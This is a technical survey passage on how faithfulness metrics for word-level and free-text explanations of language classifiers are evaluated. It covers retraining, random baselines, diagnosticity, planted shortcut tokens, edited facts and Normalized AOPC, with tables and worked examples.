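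Song and colleagues tested this on real images by smoothing the heat-maps before running ROAR. Smoothing uses neither the model nor the picture, so it can't add information about either. Yet one kind of smoothing improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, probably because smoothing makes ROAR remove solid patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings. On photographs of birds, a retrained classifier was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when the missing half was one random rectangle. For the same reason, retraining on text could favour explanations that pick out whole phrases, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

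### Teaching a model to accept gaps

Another approach is to train the model on incomplete text before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues' version, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. When random words were missing, the models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of operator for removing words made almost no difference.

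Unlike ROAR, Counterfactual Training lets the tester explain and test the same model. It also changed the scores considerably. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points. The Anchors technique searches for a set of words that almost always produces the same prediction.

| Technique (lower is better) | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
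| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary models but did worse than LIME on the models given Counterfactual Training, where most of the gap between LIME and integrated gradients also disappeared. Comprehensiveness usually fell with this training. On BoolQ, a random search that kept the highest-scoring set of words reached 55.8 on the ordinary models and 31.6 after Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues concluded that it is easier to score well on the metrics when the inputs are strange, because some odd fragment will usually push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

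That may be right, but the training could also have changed what the models rely on. Training on fragments can encourage a model to spread its reliance over more words, so that removing a few matters less. The lower comprehensiveness would then accurately reflect a change in the model. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the small loss in accuracy doesn't show that the models still reach their answers in the same way.

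Training a model on random fragments may also not prepare it for the fragments an explanation produces, which aren't random. The model might handle typical gaps well but still respond oddly to the ones a technique selects. Feng and colleagues got no benefit from random fragments in their own training, although that training had a different goal.

F-Fidelity, a method presented at ICLR in 2025, also relies on extra training. Basu and Chakraborty, who propose a competing method, say it fine-tunes the model to adapt to perturbed inputs, which takes hours for each combination of model and dataset. They object that it shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood such inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model people actually use. Hase and colleagues had made a similar objection to an earlier method that trained a separate model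 just for evaluation.

One developer's definition of faithfulness, given in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), has two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input. The second, validity, is that the model's training included such alterations. An ordinary classifier is not trained on inputs with words removed, so deleting words fails the validity condition, however well the scores predict the result.

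Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to meet these conditions. During training, a random share of each text's tokens is masked, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them, so texts with masked words resemble its training data. Andreas Madsen and colleagues had introduced masking at the fine-tuning stage in a 2024 paper, and they extended it to the initial training.

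The validity condition is sensible, but it would rule out most published deletion scores, and it comes from a company whose own model satisfies it by design. The condition is also only half of the definition. Steerling-8B's score for a word is the change in output when that word alone is masked, so it has the same weakness as CORR with redundant pairs such as "superb, magnificent". The model would be familiar with every input in the test, but the scores would still fail to predict the effect of masking both words.

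### Erasing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to reduce the damage by erasing every word a little instead of a few words completely. Their soft metrics set a random selection of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. If a word's saliency score is a, then

- for soft comprehensiveness, each number survives with probability 1 − a
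- for soft sufficiency, each number survives with probability a

With Explanation A's scores, soft comprehensiveness erases about half of the embedding of "superb", 30% of "finish" and 10% of "but", and leaves the other words intact. With Explanation B's scores, it erases more of "but" and less of "finish". The measure therefore tests the two explanations differently even though their top three words are the same, and it requires no cut-off.

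Zhao and Aletras checked how often each metric scored a real explanation above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better, but random guessing would give 50%. Ties may partly explain the low figures, because both versions of comprehensiveness replace negative values with zero, and a tie counts as a failure. The gain also varied by task, and on MultiRC soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse than the ordinary version (40.6% against 43.4%).

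The soft metrics can also reward an explanation that doesn't distinguish between words. If every word gets a score of 0.9, the comprehensiveness test erases 90% of the text and the sufficiency test erases only 10%, so the explanation would do well on both. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples looks like a case of this. Integrated gradients gave similar scores to all the words in a sports report, and got 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, where 1 is about the best possible. The formulas also need scores between 0 and 1, so a technique with negative scores has to rescale them, which affects how much of the text is erased.

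A half-erased embedding isn't a real word either. It may be less unusual as an input than a missing word, because many networks are trained with dropout, a similar kind of random erasure, but Zhao and Aletras didn't directly measure how unusual the inputs were.

### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty's method, ICE, leaves the model alone and accepts that the test inputs will be damaged. It compares the explanation with random sets of words of the same size, which cause a similar amount of damage. The tester keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates the normalised score retention:

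retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction. A retention of 1 means the kept words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. The tester also computes retention for 50 random sets of words. The win rate is the share of those sets with lower retention than the explanation.

ICE uses two operators on the words an explanation did not select. Deletion removes them, while retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that point to a label. In the paper's example, the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the full text a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50.

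| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the deletion result "faithful" and the infill result "weakly faithful", but their rules count any win rate above 60% as faithful, so both should get the same verdict. The example also has only five words, which make ten possible pairs. One of these is the explanation itself, and ties count as losses, so even the best pair would win only about 90% of the time on average. The infilled text, "gorgeous a seductive an", is not obviously closer to normal English than "gorgeous seductive", although the paper presents infill as more natural.

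The main experiments covered seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, four English datasets, and attention and gradient explanations. The models are small and older, but their internals are open to inspection, which both techniques require. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation type had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanation usually did worse than randomly chosen words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient explanations, which often gave their highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

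Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is too close to 50% to call worse than random, because the published margin of error for a comparable result is about five points either way. The other nine are more worrying, especially GPT-2's gradient explanations on e-SNLI, which won only 29.5% of the time, a problem that a raw sufficiency score would not have revealed.

Switching the operator moved the attention win rate across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, in five of 28 cases:

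| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is atypical. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points in favour of deletion, or 2.4 points when direction is ignored. Three of the five changes came from gaps of less than nine points that happened to straddle the threshold. Gaps were larger on long film reviews, exceeding 20 points in favour of infill for both Llama models.

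The extreme case still matters to anyone choosing an explanation technique. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, gradients had a win rate of about 83% under both deletion and infill. Attention looked slightly better than gradients under deletion but far worse under infill.

Prompt wording could matter more than the operator. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 63.7% with one prompt and 95.5% with another. Accuracy was 31% with both, about the same as guessing among three labels.

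Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether the win rate correlates with agreement between the explanations and human markings on e-SNLI. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for all three models. With roughly 350 to 490 texts per model, they could have missed a weak correlation of up to about 0.14, but a strong one is unlikely.

A separate test on BERT may understate how often explanations beat chance. For three of the five datasets, the share of individual explanations significantly better than random was 0% for all four techniques. With 100 random sets, however, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If the paper's correction for multiple testing covered all 500 texts, about 50 of them would have to reach that minimum before any could count as significant. The true share could then be as high as 10% where 0% was reported. The nonzero shares were 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%, all above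 10%, which is consistent with this.

ICE's preliminary tests on written reasoning remove whole sentences instead of words. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, raw comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%. Removing almost any of the reasoning had a large effect, and the selected steps were usually less important than random ones.

Comparing explanations with random sets of equal size is an easy and sensible precaution, whichever operator the tester uses. It doesn't fully remove the out-of-distribution problem, because two sets of equal size can cause different amounts of damage, as the scattered pixels and the rectangle did in Song and colleagues' experiment. The test is also easy to pass. On film reviews, a fixed list of sentiment words would probably beat random words without using the model at all. Hooker and colleagues included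 a control of this kind, a filter that marks the edges in a picture.

The figures in ICE need independent checking. It is a March 2026 preprint with no journal or conference listed, and some of its results conflict. In the main results, GPT-2's attention explanations have a win rate of 15.8% on French reviews, one of the paper's leading examples of explanations that are worse than random. A table on rationale length gives 49.0% for the same model, language and 20% cut-off, which is no different from chance. The figures for gradient explanations conflict in the same way, at 14.8% and 49.6%.

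## How can a metric itself be tested?

A comparison with random words shows whether an explanation beats chance on a metric, but not whether the metric measures faithfulness. Researchers have no reference explanation to check the metric against because, as the AI company Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. They have therefore looked for pairs of explanations where they have good reason to think one is more faithful, even if they can't say how faithful either is.

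Metrics need a check of this kind because they can contradict each other. Chan and colleagues give an example from a CNN trained on short film-review sentences. Four techniques explained its output for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The table shows how sufficiency and DFFOT (the fraction of words deleted before the label flips) ranked the explanations, with 1 as the best.

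| Technique | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by DFFOT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

Both rankings could be right, since sufficiency keeps the top words and DFFOT deletes them. A single sentence also doesn't show how often the two metrics conflict. But anyone choosing between LIME and word omission would need a reason to trust one metric over the other.

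### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues proposed judging a metric by its diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(metric F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To build each pair, they picked a text at random and generated explanation u for the model's output with one of six techniques, also chosen at random. The six were LIME, word omission, and the mean and L2 versions of saliency and integrated gradients. For explanation v, they gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. They assumed that u was more faithful because its scores depend on the model and v's don't. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, and counted how often each metric gave u the strictly better score.

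The assumption will be wrong for some pairs, because a poor technique can do worse than a lucky guess. Chan and colleagues proved that if the assumption fails with probability at most ε, the error in the measured diagnosticity is also at most ε. They presumed that ε was small but didn't measure it. If it were 10%, a measured diagnosticity of 76.7% could correspond to a true value anywhere from 74% to 85%. That range is wider than the gaps between the best metrics.

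The planted-word results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that the assumption is reasonable for BERT. Even mean gradients, one of the weakest options, found far more of the planted words than random scores would.

The table gives diagnosticity as a percentage and the average number of times the tester has to run the model for each text. SST contains short sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains long film reviews, and AG contains news stories.

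| Metric | BERT: SST | BERT: IMDB | BERT: AG | CNN: SST | CNN: IMDB | CNN: AG | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| CORR | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 87.1 |
| DFFOT | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 39.4 |
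| DFMIT | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the two highest averages for both models. Their advantage over monotonicity is mostly speed. On long film reviews, monotonicity took 193 model runs per text, while the other two took five. The scores were closer. Monotonicity came first in three of the six settings and comprehensiveness in the other three, and for the CNN all three averages were within 0.7 points of each other.

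DFMIT, which checks whether deleting the top word changes the label, scores far below a coin toss, mainly because ties earn nothing. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so u and v usually both score 0. If ties earned half a point, the average result of breaking them at random, DFMIT would average at most 54% for BERT and 55% for the CNN, so it is better described as uninformative than as wrong. DFFOT also loses points to ties, because both explanations score 1 when the label never changes.

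CORR has an unfair advantage because word omission passes it automatically and so nearly always beats random scores. About a sixth of the pairs came from word omission. If word omission beat random scores in all of them, CORR's average for BERT on the other five techniques was about 60%, compared with the published 67%.

Diagnosticity also depends on the models, techniques and datasets used to measure it. When Zhao and Aletras made the same kind of comparison with different ones, ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored only about half the averages that Chan and colleagues reported, though some of the gap may again come from ties.

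### From better than random to slightly better

People who use these metrics usually want to know whether LIME is better than integrated gradients, where the difference may be small, rather than whether it is better than random numbers. A metric with high diagnosticity could be useless for this comparison. On film reviews, for example, almost any explanation that highlights words of praise or blame will beat a random one, so a metric could do well on Chan and colleagues' pairs without being sensitive to which of those words the model used.

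Even on these easy pairs, comprehensiveness failed to identify the real explanation about a quarter of the time, so it is unreliable for judging a single explanation. Averaging over many texts removes much of the random error, so a metric that is right three times in four would very probably distinguish a real technique from random scores over a few hundred texts.

However, averaging doesn't remove a bias that favours one technique. If a deletion metric scores LIME too highly because LIME also works by deleting words, LIME's average over 8,000 texts will still be too high. Comparing LIME with random scores can't reveal this bias, because LIME is expected to beat them and the bias makes that result more likely.

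One way to make the pairs harder would be to add increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and see whether its score falls steadily. This would test small differences, but it assumes that noise always makes the explanation worse. Chan and colleagues suggested instead using a simple model such as linear regression, whose weights are a faithful explanation by construction. A metric that passes this test might still fail on BERT, because deletion metrics have most trouble when words interact, and words don't interact in a linear model.

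### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues kept the neural network and controlled what it learned. They added artificial tokens to copies of real texts and changed the labels to match, so that they knew which tokens a faithful explanation should rank highest. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token decides the label, with "#0" for one class and "#1" for the other.
- The same token counts only if another special token is also in the text.
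- Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The more complicated shortcuts have equivalents in real data. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT largely ignored the text of film reviews that contained a rating such as "7 / 10", where a "7" by itself would not have revealed the label.

The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. This made the tokens less unusual and kept the model from relying on one token without checking for the other.

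They then tested whether the network had learned the shortcut. On test sets where every text contained one, models trained on data with shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The shortcut was therefore the only useful evidence about the labels in those test sets, and the models trained with it were using it. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

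Precision is the share of planted tokens among the k top-ranked tokens, where k is the number planted. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a tester has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If an explanation ranks two planted tokens first and fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

Bastings and colleagues used this protocol to compare explanation techniques, but it could also supply pairs for testing a metric. Suppose a tester adds "#1", which always means positive, to "slow start but a superb finish", and the model returns "positive" with probability 1.00. Deleting "#1" restores the original sentence and its probability of 0.90, so an explanation that correctly ranks "#1" first gets a comprehensiveness of only 0.10.

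If the tester adds "#0" instead, the model returns "negative" with probability 1.00, and deleting "#0" lowers this to 0.10, so an equally correct explanation now scores 0.90. An explanation that ranks "superb" first would score about zero in both cases. Comprehensiveness would rank the right explanation higher both times, but that explanation's score would depend heavily on whether the planted token pointed to the same label as the rest of the text.

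Planted tokens would also allow finer comparisons than random scores do, such as between an explanation that ranks the token first and one that ranks it third. But this test is unusually favourable to deletion metrics, because deleting a planted token leaves a normal text rather than the damaged one left by deleting a word like "superb". The evidence is also concentrated in one or two tokens, so a metric could pass this test and still do badly on a review that expresses its opinion in many places.

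### Giving the model nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed the signal altogether. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and another contained punctuation marks that each appeared once per string. Neither model could learn anything useful, and their F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.55.

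A fair explanation technique should not consistently favour any position or token here. Several techniques did, and plain gradients were usually the most biased towards particular positions. The researchers measured this bias as the distance from an even spread, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. For BERT on the strings of unique punctuation marks, the distance was 0.44 for plain gradients and between 0.23 and 0.31 for the other five techniques.

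Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reflect this difference. With each technique's top token as the rationale, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 and sufficiency from −0.07 to 0.00 across all techniques and both models. Kamp and colleagues concluded that the metrics can't detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task. They suggested using near-zero scores to check the model instead, since the scores correctly indicate that the model found no hidden clues in the data.

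A value near zero is normally bad for comprehensiveness but good for sufficiency. A tester who looked only at sufficiency would therefore rate all six techniques as excellent, even though random tokens would presumably score about the same.

The result may also come partly from how the metrics are calculated. Kamp and colleagues describe them as changes in the probability of the correct label, but the correct labels were random. If deleting a token makes one label more likely, it makes the other less likely by the same amount, so the changes would cancel out over a balanced test set even if every deletion had a large effect. The −0.07 is further from zero than cancellation would suggest, so this may not be the full explanation. Tracking the predicted label would have avoided the problem.

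### Editing what the model knows

Random scores can serve as the bad explanation when explanations are lists of numbers, but when they are sentences, random text is too obviously wrong to be a useful comparison. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created more believable pairs of explanations by changing facts in the model. They call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity.

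In the main example, one copy of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful only to the first copy. A metric passes if, when applied to that copy, it scores this explanation higher than the equivalent explanation about a lawyer.

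The main experiments made these changes by stating the new fact in the prompt. A follow-up made them with MEMIT, a method that alters the model's weights. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, both small models from 2024. The tests covered checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category, and answering questions that need several steps.

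All the metrics were for free-text explanations, so the results don't apply directly to comprehensiveness or sufficiency on words. Two of the metrics apply to an explanation given after the answer. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, and CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. CC-SHAP also applies to reasoning that the model writes before answering. The other four alter that reasoning and measure how the model's confidence changes. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, Early Answering cuts it short, Adding Mistakes inserts errors and Paraphrasing rewords it.

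Each cell gives the score for Qwen and then for Gemma. A metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

| Metric | Checking facts | Counting objects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
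| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric significantly above chance on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava wrote that no other metric significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions. But CC-SHAP scored 0.66 for Gemma, well above what chance would normally produce on 200 questions.

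The table leaves out the analogy task because the edits probably failed there. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how predictable each explanation was to the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They call their main analogy results unreliable, and the scores support this: CC-SHAP, applied to reasoning before the answer, scored 0.32 with Qwen and 0.94 with Gemma.

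The scores also depend on how Zaman and Srivastava counted ties. They gave a tie half a point in the published paper but nothing in an earlier version. With Qwen on the fact-checking task, simulatability scored 0.501 in the published paper and 0.013 in the earlier version. The lower score makes simulatability look nearly always wrong, when it probably just failed to distinguish the two explanations. They also named Paraphrasing as the most reliable metric in the earlier version, and Filler Tokens in the published one.

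Ties are common when a metric records only whether the answer changed. On fact-checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.500, against 0.828 for the version that measures the change in confidence. DFMIT and DFFOT also did worse than comprehensiveness in Chan and colleagues' results. In both studies, metrics that use probabilities tended to do better than metrics that only count changed answers, although the yes-or-no version of Paraphrasing did better than the continuous one on three of the four tasks.

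Damaged inputs affected these metrics too. Early Answering originally kept the first third of an explanation's characters, which often cut it off mid-sentence. Cutting at a more natural point narrowed the gap between Qwen and Gemma on every task except analogies. Filler Tokens originally replaced each character with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with one set of dots improved the metric on every task except counting.

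Putting the new fact in the prompt may make the test too easy. If the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, the faithful explanation repeats the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it. Counting the words that the prompt and the explanation share could identify most of the faithful explanations without running the model. Editing the weights avoids this problem, and Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the two methods except on fact-checking. But MEMIT's edits were also much less successful on that task, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the prompt makes the test too easy.

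The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves to emphasise the edited facts, because the models' explanations often omitted those facts. This makes the order of each pair more certain but the pairs less realistic. A misleading explanation from a model is more likely to leave out a reason than to name the wrong profession.

Researchers already disagree about how to treat omissions. One way to test written reasoning is to plant a hint in the prompt and call the reasoning unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other metrics. Even when researchers plant the cause themselves, they have to decide how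 much of it an explanation must mention.

### Agreement between techniques

Another option is to compare techniques with each other. If several independent techniques highlight the same words, it seems reasonable to trust them more than one that highlights different words. Jain and Wallace, for example, treated attention's weak correlation with gradient scores as evidence against using attention as an explanation.

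In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether rank correlation between explanation techniques measures the quality of an explanation. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other techniques on two kinds of network. In most cases, no two techniques agreed, so attention's low correlation with LIME was no more evidence against attention than against LIME. They concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation.

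Their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), found no strong correlation between any of the techniques on a Transformer, and urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. It recommended that people check whether explanations fit their intuition for a particular use. That may help someone choose a readable explanation, but it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, which rank correlation also failed to test.

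Rank correlation also gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. Kendall's tau, a common version, counts the pairs of words that two explanations put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six words form 15 pairs. If two explanations agree on the top two words but reverse the order of the other four, tau is (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20. If they disagree about which word comes first but agree on everything else, tau is (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87. A reader who looks only at the top two words would find the explanations in the first example nearly interchangeable, but their correlation is much lower than in the second.

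Kamp and colleagues offer some evidence for being suspicious of outlier techniques. In all six combinations of artificial dataset and model, the technique whose favoured positions differed most from the others' was also the most biased. The same was true for favoured tokens in four of the six combinations. But this pattern depends on the other techniques being closer to unbiased. If most techniques share a bias, the outlier may be the only good one. Shared biases are plausible because many techniques use the same gradients, including four of the six techniques in this study.

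### Do these tests assume what they should prove?

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2022), Ju, Zhang and colleagues described three mistakes in the way researchers evaluate explanations. The first is to assume that a model reasons as people do. Because it may not, human markings can't be used to test an explanation's faithfulness. The second is to treat one technique's explanation as the correct answer when judging another technique. The third is to call a technique unreliable because its explanation changes after a small change to the input, when the model's reasoning may also have changed.

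The most serious problem for deletion metrics is that they treat one explanation technique as the correct answer. Deleting words and recording the effect is itself a way of explaining a model, so a metric that does this may mostly measure how closely other techniques resemble deletion. Word omission's perfect score on CORR is the clearest example, and LIME's good results in ERASER may be a milder one. Ju and colleagues urged researchers to work on reducing these problems instead of pursuing better scores under unreliable evaluations.

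One defence of word-deletion metrics is that deleting a word is an experiment on the model, so the result doesn't depend on any explanation technique. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.45 when "superb" is deleted, that drop is a fact about the model. Hase and colleagues made a similar point about replacing words. This argument justifies the measurement well, but it is a weaker reason to call it a measure of faithfulness, because deletion, masking and replacement are all real experiments and can rank explanations differently. Researchers still need a reason to believe that the one they choose best represents how the model used the original text.

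Chan and colleagues' test assumes only that real techniques usually beat random scores, which is a weaker assumption than having a correct answer. A metric can therefore pass without agreeing with any one technique in detail. But the pairs came from techniques that share some of the metrics' methods, as with CORR, so the objection still partly applies.

Planted tokens and edited facts provide a stronger test of a metric, because the evidence about what the model uses comes from its training or from the edit. Researchers can also check some of the assumptions behind these methods. Bastings and colleagues could confirm that their models had learned the shortcut, and a separate test revealed the failed analogy edits. It is still uncertain whether a metric that works on these artificial cases also works on ordinary ones.

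A metric would be more credible if it passed several tests with different assumptions rather than just one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well against random scores in Chan and colleagues' study, but Zaman and Srivastava didn't include them. Bastings and colleagues used planted words to rank techniques rather than metrics. Measuring the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on pairs built from planted words would combine two of these methods without requiring a new dataset or a new kind of model.

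## Can scores be compared between models, and can they be inflated?

Chan and colleagues' pairs always explained the same model's output. Researchers also compare scores between models, for example to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. This is riskier, because a deletion score depends on how strongly the model reacts to missing words as well as on how well the explanation ranks the words. If a model's confidence drops sharply whenever any word is deleted, almost every explanation of it will have high comprehensiveness.

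Carton and colleagues scored human rationales at different points in RoBERTa's training. The model's accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept fluctuating. Since the rationales stayed the same, the changes must have come from the model.

### Perfect explanations with different scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with two linear models small enough to work out by hand. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, so its output is the sum of its weights. From largest to smallest, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model (f₁) and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second (f₂). Both models return 1.0, and for both the weights are a completely faithful explanation.

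Averaged over deleting one input at a time from the top of the ranking, comprehensiveness is:

f₁: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

f₂: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Deleting the lowest-ranked inputs first gives sufficiency, which also favours f₂ (0.35 against 0.50, where lower is better). The explanation of f₂ gets better scores only because f₂ relies on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable in a model, but recommend measuring it separately, with entropy.

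These scores are also the lowest and highest that any order of deletion can reach, so AOPC must be between 0.50 and 0.75 for f₁ and between 0.35 and 0.90 for f₂. A score of 0.75 is therefore the maximum for f₁ but well below the maximum for f₂.

The limits of real networks differ too. On 339 short Yelp reviews of businesses, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be high for the first model and low for the second. Part of the gap between the limits may arise because the RoBERTa model hadn't been trained on this kind of text, but researchers often compare models under such conditions.

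### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Normalized AOPC, measures how far a score lies between the two limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The best score is 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, and the worst scores are the reverse. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score lower by 1, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower limit.) Both f₁ and f₂ now get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, as perfect explanations should.

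Normalising can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit | Comprehensiveness | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The explanation of Model 2 has the better raw score, but it gets only halfway to the best score that any ranking could achieve for that model. The explanation of Model 1 is close to the best possible for its model.

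The limits are difficult to find. The exact version tries every order of deletion, and a 12-word text has about 479 million orders. But AOPC depends only on which words are missing at each step, so a program can work out the best and worst orders from the model's outputs for the text's 4,096 possible remnants. A 50-word review has about a quadrillion remnants, so long texts need an approximation.

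Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows a few promising orders and drops the rest:

1. Delete each word in turn and keep the B words whose deletion lowers the model's output most.
2. Extend each of these partial orders by every remaining word, and again keep the B with the largest total fall.
3. Continue until no words remain. The best complete order gives the upper limit.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest falls, to find the lower limit.

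This takes about B × N² model runs for a text of N words, while an ordinary AOPC takes N. With B = 5, BERT took about a minute on a fast graphics processor for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. The tester chooses B by doubling it until the limits stop changing.

A beam width of five was enough for most of the datasets, but the AG news stories needed 1,000. A story of median length, 37 words, then takes nearly 1.4 million model runs. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models react only when certain words are deleted together, which a narrow search can miss. But the limits don't depend on the explanation, so a tester can reuse them for every technique.

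### How the rankings changed

The main experiments used eight explanation techniques and 12 models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table gives Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised rankings, where 1 means that normalising did not change the ranking.

| Dataset | Models, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Techniques, by comprehensiveness | Techniques, by sufficiency |
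|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

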